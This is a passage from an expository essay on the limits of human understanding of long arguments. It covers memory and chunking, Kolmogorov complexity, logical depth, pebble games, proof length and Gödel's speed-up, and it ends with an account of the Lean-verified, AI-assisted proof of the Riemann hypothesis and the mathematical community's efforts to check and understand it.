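The hints therefore prevented the harm, but students didn't understand more than they would have after ordinary practice. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), reports better results from a smaller experiment. Physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class on the same material. But the experiment covered only two lessons, and the researchers tested the students straight afterwards, so it's unclear how much they would have remembered a year later.

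Adults who already have relevant skills can also learn less when they rely on an assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant then averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do much better than those who let it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

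These results make sense if people understand long arguments by building up chunks. SF needed more than 230 hours to learn his method, and nobody could have done the practice for him. A student who copies a finished solution skips the work that would have turned its steps into chunks they could recognise next time. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but that may only make skipping the work more tempting. An assistant that explains one step at a time and waits for the student to try the next is more like a teacher, and there is no obvious reason it should harm understanding.

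### Can people relate many parts without holding them all in mind?

Halford's participants could do no better than guess when there were five variables, but anyone with a pencil can calculate the size of such an interaction. With four variables there are sixteen bars. Subtracting each frozen cake's bar from that of the matching fresh cake leaves eight differences. Subtracting carrot from chocolate then leaves four numbers, subtracting iced from plain leaves two, and subtracting low-fat from rich leaves one. The calculation takes fifteen subtractions, or 31 with five variables, and each involves only two numbers.

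The person now has a single number, say 3, and may have no idea what it means. But if they look back over the subtractions, they may notice that every bar was used exactly once and that its sign follows a simple rule. A bar is added if an even number of the words "frozen", "carrot", "iced" and "low-fat" apply to its cake, and subtracted if an odd number do.

Anyone who knows this rule can see that raising one bar by a point would change the result by exactly one point, up or down. They could say the same about ten variables and 1,024 bars, which nobody could picture. So they understand how the result depends on all the bars, although they never hold more than a few in mind. They would need a different explanation to understand why anyone would prefer a carrot cake fresh.

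People can therefore grasp a relation among many parts when it follows a rule that has only a few parts. If the 1,024 heights are unrelated, a person can look up any of them on paper, and there is nothing else to understand. An enlarged mind could hold them all at once, but there would still be no pattern to find. Some cognitive scientists argue that a small capacity helps people generalise because they can't store every case.

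The difficult cases have a rule that people can see only after comparing many parts. Writing the parts down prevents forgetting, but people can still hold only a few in mind at once, so they have to compare them a few at a time, which can take too long. Suppose a pattern involves four parts out of fifty, and nobody knows which four. There are 230,300 possible sets of four, and someone who spent ten seconds on each would need about 640 hours, or sixteen weeks of full-time work, to look at them all. With five hundred parts there are more than 2.5 billion sets, which would take the same person over 800 years without a break.

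A computer could go through all of these in minutes if someone could tell it what kind of pattern to look for. The person would then have only four parts to understand. If the pattern had twenty parts that had to be considered together, and nobody could group them into chunks, the computer might still find it, but the person would be no better at understanding it than Halford's participants were with five variables.

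## How much memory and time can an explanation demand?

Computer scientists can sometimes work out exactly how much memory and time a particular explanation needs, which we can't learn by measuring people's memory and speed. They distinguish an explanation's length, the time it takes (the number of steps needed to work through it), and the space it takes (how much a person or machine has to keep in memory at any one moment). Quanta Magazine (2025) traces the precise definitions of time and space to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. An explanation may need a lot of one of these and very little of the others.

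### Facts with no short account

A string of a million ones can be described as "write 1 a million times", but the results of a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print it. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, because adding a translator of fixed length converts a program from one language to another. *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (Zurek, 1989) uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the disorder of a physical system.

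Most strings have no short description, and this can be proved by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. Shortening one of them by at least ten bits requires a program of at most n − 10 bits. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs of exactly that length, half as many that are one bit shorter, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2⁹, or 512, can be shortened by at least ten bits, and fewer than one in 500,000 by at least twenty.

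Some facts are too long for any unaided person to take in. A record of a trillion coin tosses fills 125 gigabytes, and a person takes in perhaps two to ten gigabytes in a lifetime. Someone with a large enough memory could take in the whole record but would understand hardly anything new, because the tosses have no pattern to grasp. A more interesting case is a full account of why a species has the body it has. The theory of natural selection is short, but the account would also need a long list of accidents, and no theory could replace most of that list.

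When people fail to find a short description, they usually can't prove that there isn't one. If a program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, someone could use it to write a second program, a few thousand bits long, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But no program that short can print such a string, so the first program can't exist.

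Proofs are slightly different, because anyone who has a proof could in principle look for a shorter one by checking every shorter sequence of symbols. But for a proof 1,000 symbols long, written with fifty different symbols, there are more than 10¹⁶⁹⁰ sequences to check, so mathematicians can't use this method to find out whether the four colour theorem has a proof they would like better.

### Short rules with slow consequences

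The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth for things that are easy to describe but slow to work out. The teaching site Complexity Explorer defines it as the time needed to reproduce a string from its shortest description. Bennett's full definition also allows slightly longer descriptions, since a few extra bits can sometimes save a lot of time. A deep string comes from a short program that runs for a long time. A string of a million ones is shallow, and so is a record of a million coin tosses, because the shortest program for the tosses contains the whole list and only has to print it.

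The rules of chess fit on a page, and computers have used them to work out perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces. These endings cover more than 400 trillion positions, and someone who looked at one a second would need about 13 million years to see them all. In some positions one side can force a win, but only after more than 500 moves, and strong players who replay such a win can't see the point of most of the moves. The only explanation anyone can give for why White wins may be that White has a reply to everything Black can do, along with a table of the replies.

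The table is much longer than the rules, but it saves the reader from repeating the search, as a written proof saves a mathematician from having to find the proof again. Perhaps some concepts would make the long wins easy to follow, as "pin" and "fork" do for ordinary positions. Bennett's measure doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the time needed to produce the whole table, and a person might understand why White wins without producing it.

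### Following a proof with four places

Computer scientists use a pebble game to work out how much space a chain of reasoning takes. According to *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity* (2010), they devised such games to study programming languages and compilers, the programs that translate those languages for a machine. To play, we draw a proof as a diagram, with a dot for each statement and arrows to it from the statements it directly follows from. A pebble on a dot means that the person has that statement in mind. There are three rules:

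- The player may put a pebble on a premise at any time.
- The player may put a pebble on any other statement if everything it directly follows from has a pebble.
- The player may take a pebble off at any time.

The aim is to get a pebble onto the conclusion with as few pebbles as possible on the diagram at once. *On the Relative Strength of Pebbling and Resolution* (2010) interprets this minimum as the memory the corresponding computation needs.

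Suppose a proof has four premises, A, B, C and D. E follows from A and B, F follows from C and D, and the conclusion follows from E and F. The player puts pebbles on A and B, then on E, and removes the pebbles from A and B. Adding pebbles to C and D brings the total to three, and adding one to F brings it to four. The player can then remove the pebbles from C and D and put one on the conclusion. Three pebbles are not enough, because the player has to remember E while working out F from C and D.

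Doubling the number of premises adds only one place in memory, since the reader has to remember one result from the first half while working on the second. So eight premises need five places, sixteen need six, and 1,024 need twelve, even though the proof from 1,024 premises contains 2,047 statements. If each statement in a proof follows from the one before and one new premise, three places are enough however long the proof is.

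People can hold about four unfamiliar items in mind, so an unaided person could just about manage the proof with four premises, provided each statement counts as one item. With eight premises they would need paper or practice. With paper, a person can manage even the proof with 1,024 premises, because the twelve statements fit on one sheet and each step involves only three of them. But they still have to go through all 2,047 statements.

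Some proofs take much more space. Mathematicians have constructed diagrams for which the number of pebbles needed grows almost in proportion to the number of statements, whatever order the player works in. A long enough proof of this kind would exceed even a working memory a thousand times as large as ours, but a thick enough notebook could hold the statements needed.

Real proofs also use the same lemma, or intermediate result, in several places. Anyone who can't keep the lemma has to prove it again each time, so having too little memory makes the proof take longer. In a series of twenty lemmas where each one after the first uses the previous one twice, someone who writes them down proves each lemma once, but someone who has no paper and forgets each lemma after using it has to prove the first one 2¹⁹ times, or more than half a million.

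### Trading memory for time

The pebble game assumes that each place holds one result, but computers can sometimes get round this. Suppose a machine's memory contains the numbers a = 5 and b = 8, which it will need later. It has to multiply x = 2 by y = 3 but has no free room to store x and y. It can add them to the numbers already there and use the identity

xy = (a + x)(b + y) − (a + x)b − a(b + y) + ab

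With these numbers, the right-hand side is 77 − 56 − 55 + 40 = 6. The machine then subtracts x and y, which restores the original 5 and 8. It has used no extra memory apart from a running total, but it had to recompute x and y each time it added or subtracted them.

James Cook and Ian Mertz used a more elaborate version of this trick to evaluate trees like the one in the pebble game, in which a machine computes each value from the values below it. The obvious method stores up to one value for each level of the tree. Computer scientists had thought roughly this much memory might be necessary, until Cook and Mertz showed that it isn't (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026, *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*).

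In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), the computer scientist Ryan Williams used Cook and Mertz's method to prove that a machine can carry out any computation of t steps with memory proportional to √(t log t). He divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on what a few earlier blocks left in memory, so the blocks form a tree about t/b levels high, with values about b bits long. The obvious method would store t/b values of b bits each, which takes t bits and saves nothing. Cook and Mertz's method needs only about b + (t/b) log b bits, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

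For a trillion steps, this comes to about 6.3 million bits, leaving out constant factors. The best previous general method, from the 1970s, needed about 25 billion. Williams's theorem covers Turing machines with several tapes, which must move along a tape to reach stored data. For ordinary computers, which can jump straight to any memory location, Henzinger and colleagues report a result that OpenAI released in September 2026. It reduces the memory to roughly t to the power ⅘, or about four billion bits for a trillion steps. Williams (2026), in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, announced further extensions, which he proved with Danil Sibgatullin.

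By Williams's formula, a million-step computation would still need about 4,500 bits of memory, far more than anyone can hold in their head. The method is also extremely slow. According to Henzinger and colleagues, its running time grows like 2 to the power √(t log t), which for a trillion steps is a number with almost two million digits. For much of that time, the memory holds mixtures like the 7 and the 11 in the example, which mean nothing until the machine subtracts the 5 and the 8. But a person who wants to understand a step has to think about its parts separately. So the theorem shows how little memory a machine needs to get an answer, and a person may need more than that to understand it.

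The theorem also implies that extra memory can't always replace speed. Williams shows that a machine can solve some problems with memory proportional to the input length n, but no machine with several tapes can solve them in, say, n to the power 1.99 steps, however much memory it has. One natural problem with a lower limit of this kind is deciding whether any string satisfies every checker in a list of simple pattern-checkers. The time needed must grow at least as fast as the square of the list's length, apart from logarithmic factors, and it may grow much faster. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) credits Wehar with deriving this lower limit from Williams's theorem.

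### What happens when we remove the lemmas

In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in standard systems of logic. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) goes through the argument, which gives a procedure for rewriting any proof without lemmas. But the new proof can be enormously longer. In the series of twenty lemmas, the length doubles at every level, and this is the mildest case. In proofs that use "all" and "some", the length can grow like a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with taller towers for longer proofs. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

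Definitions save length in the same way. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) first give the example of how we write numbers. Writing a million takes a million symbols in strokes but only seven in ordinary digits. They then studied mathlib, a large library of formal proofs in the Lean language. They compared the written length of each definition and theorem with its expanded length, after replacing every reference to earlier material with the full text, down to the basic terms. The written length stayed about the same at every level of the library, while the expanded length roughly doubled from one level to the next.

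The longest item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, came to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no enlarged mind could hold the theorem in this form or live long enough to read it. Yet mathematicians with ordinary brains wrote the theorem and can follow it. They also didn't have to learn an impossible number of concepts first. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) finds that a typical definition in the library rests on a chain of about seven others, and that the longest chain has sixty.

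So good definitions can help a person more than any possible increase in memory, but not in every case. Aksenov and colleagues also studied strings of symbols in which the order matters and no rules relate one string to another. Even a fairly large stock of definitions shortens these strings only by a constant factor because, as with sequences of coin tosses, there are too many different ones. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that the mathematics people do is a very small and unusually compressible part of all the mathematics that follows from the axioms.

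This may be partly because mathematicians choose subjects they can understand. If so, their success with definitions is weak evidence about explanations that nobody chose for being understandable. Even within human mathematics, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that reusable lemmas are harder to find in analysis, the field that grew out of calculus, than in algebra.

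AI systems seem to use lemmas less than people do. Aryal measured how much shorter a formal proof could be if its author proved each repeated piece once and reused it, and how much of this saving the author had actually made. Proofs from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics made 31 per cent of the possible saving, compared with 73 per cent in mathlib. Among proofs that didn't use automatic tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. In 40 per cent of the AI-written proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer overall, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. The comparison is a little unfair, because other contributors review mathlib's proofs before accepting them. But it suggests that better editing could make many AI-written proofs easier to follow without the reader needing more memory or speed.

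### What a new assumption can do

Lemmas and definitions only reorganise what a system of axioms can already prove. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by far more. To see how this is possible, take a formal system S that can do ordinary arithmetic, and consider this statement:

"This statement has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If S had a proof of the statement with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, the statement would be false, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, the statement is true. It also has a proof in S, which checks every sequence of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none of them proves the statement. That proof must itself have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, because a shorter one would make the statement false.

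We just proved the same statement in a few lines by assuming that S proves only truths. This assumption goes beyond what S can prove, since Gödel had shown earlier that S can't prove even its own consistency. If we replace 10¹⁰⁰ with a much larger number that is easy to name, the proof in S gets correspondingly longer, while ours stays almost the same.

The statement is contrived, but in 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published a less artificial example. It is a short, valid inference whose proof, in the most commonly used kind of logic, would need more symbols than the universe has room for. In a logic that also allows reasoning about all properties of numbers, the proof takes about a page.

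This is the clearest case in which a new idea works where more memory and speed don't. It doesn't show that people lack any particular idea, since people found the short proofs. But Gödel's result gives no method for finding a useful new assumption, and a false one can also make proofs very short, so people need some reason to trust it. A person with more memory and speed would have the same two problems.

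No single new assumption can shorten every long proof, either. If a formula could use a theorem's length to give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement. So some short theorems will have no proof short enough for a person, an alien or a machine to read, however many assumptions people add, as long as a computer can check the resulting proofs.

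### Working out one word by hand

At three seconds per calculation, Searle's man would need about 1,300 years to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a small language model. A much larger model may use a trillion stored numbers, called active parameters, to produce each token. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 63,000 years.

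To finish one token in an hour, the person would have to do about 556 million operations a second, so they would need to think more than 500 million times as fast. Even then, a 500-token answer would take them three weeks. They would also have to memorize the parameters, which at one byte each take up a terabyte, about 500 times as much as a person takes in over a lifetime at ten bits a second.

Many of the operations don't depend on one another, so people could share the work. If eight billion people each did one operation a second and lost no time passing on results, they would produce one token about every four minutes. They would be like the students in Dneprov's stadium, who translated a sentence without knowing it.

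In practice, no one could finish the calculation alone. But as with long multiplication, the reason for the model's answer may be much shorter than the calculation. A short explanation may exist if the trillion numbers contain regularities that people can name. Otherwise, even someone who had done the whole calculation could give only the numbers as an explanation.

### In principle and in practice

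"Possible in principle" can mean that no step is beyond a person, or that someone could finish the work in a universe like ours. Checking any formal proof, however long, is possible in the first sense. But if there is only a finite amount of matter to write on, checking a proof with 10¹⁰⁴ terms is impossible in the second. Deutsch's argument from the universal computer establishes possibility in the first sense. For the second, he has to rely on his guess that people will never run out of matter, or on somebody finding a shorter explanation.

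How much an enlarged mind would gain depends on how quickly the work grows. If the work grows in proportion to the length of an argument, someone who thinks 500 million times as fast as we do can follow an argument 500 million times as long in the same time. If the work doubles with each level, as it does when a person has to prove every lemma again each time it is used, they get only about 29 levels further (2²⁹ is about 537 million). A person of ordinary speed who writes the lemmas down can get just as far by proving 29 more of them.

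## Can mathematicians understand the machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, with no accompanying paper. Within a day or so computers had confirmed that it was correct, but nobody could explain it, and Alpöge understood only part of it.

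By early December mathematicians had been studying the proof for only two weeks, far too short a time to conclude that they will never understand it. But people and AI systems have already removed some of the obstacles, and it is becoming clearer which ones remain.

### The hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½.

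Mathematicians care about these zeros because they give information about prime numbers. An older theorem gives the average distribution of the primes, and the hypothesis, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute, is about how far they deviate from it. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million and never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version, which limits the error in the same way for primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on.

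### How computers checked it

Alpöge wrote up the proof in Lean, a program called a proof assistant. People or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's formal language. They can use powerful commands, such as one that does routine algebra, and Lean turns each command into elementary logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step. A bug in one of the commands can't get a false proof accepted, because the kernel would reject the faulty step. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

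A Lean proof can still mislead people. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

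Mathematicians had dealt with the first question in advance, since the Lean library mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement, and Sutherland (2026) reproduces it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so mathlib supplies an arbitrary one.

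A dishonest author could have changed the definition of the zeta function so that it was never zero, which would make the hypothesis trivially true. Two programs therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with mathlib's statement and found an exact match. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

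Sutherland's fastest check took three and a quarter minutes on a machine running 64 processes at once. The file it checked, with every step spelled out, is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed. A person taking in ten bits a second for sixteen hours a day would need almost 300 years to get through even the compressed file.

### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

Philosophers argued about a similar case in the 1970s, after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. Thomas Tymoczko claimed in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four colour proof. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the meaning of "proof" and relying partly on a computer experiment.

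Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not what makes it one. He seems right that an argument can be valid even if nobody can survey it. But Tymoczko was right about why people believe such theorems. Mathematicians believe the Riemann proof partly because they think the computers worked properly. That belief is very safe when so many checkers agree, and probably safer than trusting a tired referee.

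The four colour case also suggests that people can check a proof long before they understand why the theorem is true. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a shorter proof that needed 633 arrangements of regions, where Appel and Haken had needed well over a thousand. Like Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005, it made the theorem more certain but didn't give people the simple reason they wanted.

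Thurston writes in his essay on proof and progress that when Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts quickly believed it because they recognised its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Those details contained a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. By contrast, computers checked every detail of the Riemann proof before mathematicians knew its main ideas.

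Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away instead. In the past, a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but Calegari thinks proof and understanding are now clearly separate. He compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an immense library and takes it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it, and he concludes that the work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

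De Toffoli and Duede would not yet call the book a proof, since they reserve the word for arguments that people can share and learn from. On their view, the book could become a proof over the next few years without a change to any of its 17 million lines. Calegari's way of talking seems less confusing, but all three agree that the job isn't finished.

### The 250,000 pages

Many news reports said that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge had mentioned this number in a footnote to his announcement, but a few days later he apologised and said it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as writing "I find big number extremely hilarious" and puts the real length at 60,000 pages. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), reports him as saying that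 the pages were not invented but were never a suitable way to present a proof. In them, Claude had even explained that a real number different from ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½.

Neither number is much of a guide to the length of a well-written proof. Alpöge also admitted that the Lean code was "full of waste" (Imperatrice 2026, *« C’était une blague »*, in French).

### The route of the proof

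Riemann discovered that each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to the count of the primes. If we estimate the number of primes up to X, a zero with real part β makes the error in the estimate swing by roughly X to the power β, ignoring smaller factors. When X is a trillion, a zero with real part ½ causes swings of about a million, but one with real part ¾ would cause swings of about a billion.

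The new proof shows that the upward swings can't be much larger than the hypothesis allows. By a theorem of Edmund Landau, the error can't have large swings in only one direction, so this also rules out large downward swings. Therefore no zeros have real part above ½. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½, so any zero to the left of the line would have a matching zero to the right. Since there are none to the right, all the nontrivial zeros are on the line.

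The proof limits the upward swings using a determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), by Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, summarises this part. One calculation gives a lower limit for the determinant and another gives an upper limit. The main terms of the two limits are equal, so they cancel and leave an upper limit on a sum over the primes. As a simplified example, if a number D is at least 100 + P and at most 103, then P is at most 3, whatever D is.

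The idea comes from an easier analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns equations in a kind of clock arithmetic where numbers restart from zero when they reach a fixed prime. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to limit how many solutions such an equation can have. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

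Mathematicians find a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, in which Alpöge singles out Claude's way around this problem. Claude suggested a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for another repeat. For primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

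This outline is enough to answer some new questions. For example, if the determinant had limited the upward swings only to about X to the power 0.6, the same reasoning would rule out zeros with real part above 0.6, but not those between ½ and 0.6. But the outline doesn't explain why the two main terms are equal or why a chain of theta lifts can stand in for repeated zeros, and those two steps contain most of the mathematics.

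### Two weeks of digestion

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The first, about an idealised fluid, already had a human-readable proof. The second, about a more realistic fluid, had a paper with a clear general strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last, and Tao expected people to need some time to digest it, but noted that they could at least ask its human author for help.

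Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide the next day and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with the help of three AI systems. The guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), shows how the hypothesis follows from the upper limit on the sum over primes. It reduces that limit to thirteen further hypotheses, stated in the language of classical number theory, and proves none of them outright. These gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean code covers the whole argument. But a reader who mastered all 265 pages would still have to take the hardest parts on trust.

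Other people have published guides to the proof, including Zador's atlas and Bartosz Naskręcki's website, which also records who has checked what.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems, a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that Claude wrote all the code and notes under human direction. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that the compact edition was correct.

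Axiom Math's paper followed on 29 November. It extends the method to zeta functions for many other number systems, but relies on three published results without proving them again. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports.

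### How much of the difficulty was length?

At ten seconds a line, reading Alpöge's code would take more than 23 years of full-time work. The readable edition would take about 21 weeks and the compact one about five. One reading might not be enough to understand the proof, but a project of this size is well within what people can do. Sernau's rewriting saved readers of the compact edition as much time as reading more than 200 times faster would have.

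Volunteers had already tried deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but Jay reports that this removed at most 8 per cent and that the shortened version never compiled. Sernau had the definitions expanded into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result into new definitions. This method is related to how logicians remove lemmas from a proof. It exposed repetitions and detours across many files that the old definitions had hidden. Some parts also needed completely new arguments.

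The proof can probably get shorter still. One commenter said he had finished about 70 per cent of his own version in 35,000 lines, using a different AI model on an ordinary subscription.

But the shortest version isn't necessarily the easiest to understand. Sernau's readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one because its structure is clearer, and it has far more notes for human readers. Length was an obstacle at 17 million lines, but below a few hundred thousand, a reader may gain more from extra explanation than from further cuts.

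### How much was missing exposition?

Only one of the original 175,187 files contained comments. A reader could see that each step followed from earlier ones, but not why anyone would take it.

Such a file leaves out how people think about the mathematics, which Thurston illustrates with the derivative. People can think of it as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or as a rule that turns x² into 2x. These ways of thinking are very different, but the differences tend to disappear when we translate them into formal definitions. Someone with only the formal definition has to work out again how to think about the derivative.

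In September, two months before the Riemann proof, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposed that universities give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they do for a proof of an open problem. Roughly, this is an explanation that makes each step seem natural to try. An unmotivated explanation of Stepanov's argument would begin with a complicated polynomial, while a motivated one would begin with the goal of limiting the number of solutions, then use the fact that a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree to show why one might look for a polynomial with as many repeated zeros as possible.

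Sanderson's proposal addresses a problem that Thurston met in his career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Most mathematicians working on foliations left the field within a few years, though he had expected his results to attract people. They thought he was solving all its problems, and outsiders found his papers hard to learn from. Later, in his work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time teaching others how he thought, and they went on to prove many results of their own. So an unexplained proof may set back understanding if people stop working on the problem because it seems finished. The crowd in Cambridge suggests that this hasn't happened yet with the Riemann hypothesis.

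People can also write a readable proof that turns out to be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) presented a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. The draft was "all human, with no AI", and Conrad had spent months studying it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. By 25 November, according to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself considered the proof far from ready, and there seems to have been no news of a repair since. Calegari doubts that it will work, but says he could be wrong and that AI models often raise serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. Even if the proof fails, it might contain useful ideas.

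### How much was breadth?

Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Tao's first impression was that it used modern arithmetic geometry and the full power of the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Alpöge says he himself has little mastery of one of the proof's main subjects.

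Breadth also accounts for much of the original length. Jay reports that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of the code, or about 1.1 million lines. The rest built the tools for it, including much established mathematics that nobody had put into Lean before. A written paper could cite most of that mathematics in a few pages, but a reader who didn't know it would still have to learn it.

More memory and speed would help most here. Suppose the proof requires ten specialities, and a good mathematician needs three years to learn each. Learning them all would take thirty years, most of a career, but someone who learned ten times as fast could do it in three. People can understand all of these subjects, since people created them. Ordinary mathematicians can also divide the specialities among themselves, but then each understands only part of the proof.

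A better exposition could greatly reduce how much a reader has to learn. Someone who wants to use a theorem from another field often needs only its statement and a sense of why it is true, which might take a week to learn instead of three years. Nobody knows yet how often that much understanding will be enough for the Riemann proof.

In 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of some fixed line short of 1. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis* notes that human experts had unpacked that proof by October. It was a smaller result, but it shows that people can catch up with an AI on closely related questions.

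### Is a concept missing?

Alpöge thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be quite short. In the 自由時報 report, he says that if mathematicians run into real difficulty, their present framework may not be good enough. He thinks it lacks a suitable "H¹ object" for ordinary numbers.

Mathematicians already have such an object for equations in clock arithmetic, where the numbers start again from zero at a prime p. An elliptic curve comes from an equation like y² = x³ + x + 1. In this arithmetic, its number of solutions, including one extra point "at infinity", differs from p + 1 by the sum of two complex numbers, each of size √p. The difference is therefore at most 2√p, so for p = 101 the number of solutions must be between 82 and 122. The two complex numbers come from a two-dimensional space attached to the curve, called its H¹. Once mathematicians had this space, they could see why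 the corresponding zeros lie on a line.

If Alpöge is right, the present proof resembles Stepanov's. It shows that the zeros are on the line, but a better concept would make the reason clearer. A mind with enough memory to hold all 76,000 lines at once might notice the pattern that would lead it to this concept, or might feel no need to look for it.

Alpöge's hunch is worth taking seriously, partly because he also predicted that the argument would soon become much simpler, and within five days Claude had shortened it about 200-fold. But cutting repetition is easier than inventing a new theory, and mathematicians have been looking for something like this object for decades. The object may not exist, or the proof that uses it may be just as long. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, even if no new concept is needed.

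### How to tell when someone understands it

Part of understanding an explanation is being able to apply it to new cases, and Axiom Math's paper does that. But the company builds AI systems for mathematics, so the paper isn't clear evidence that any person understands the method. It would be much better evidence if a mathematician could extend the proof without a computer.

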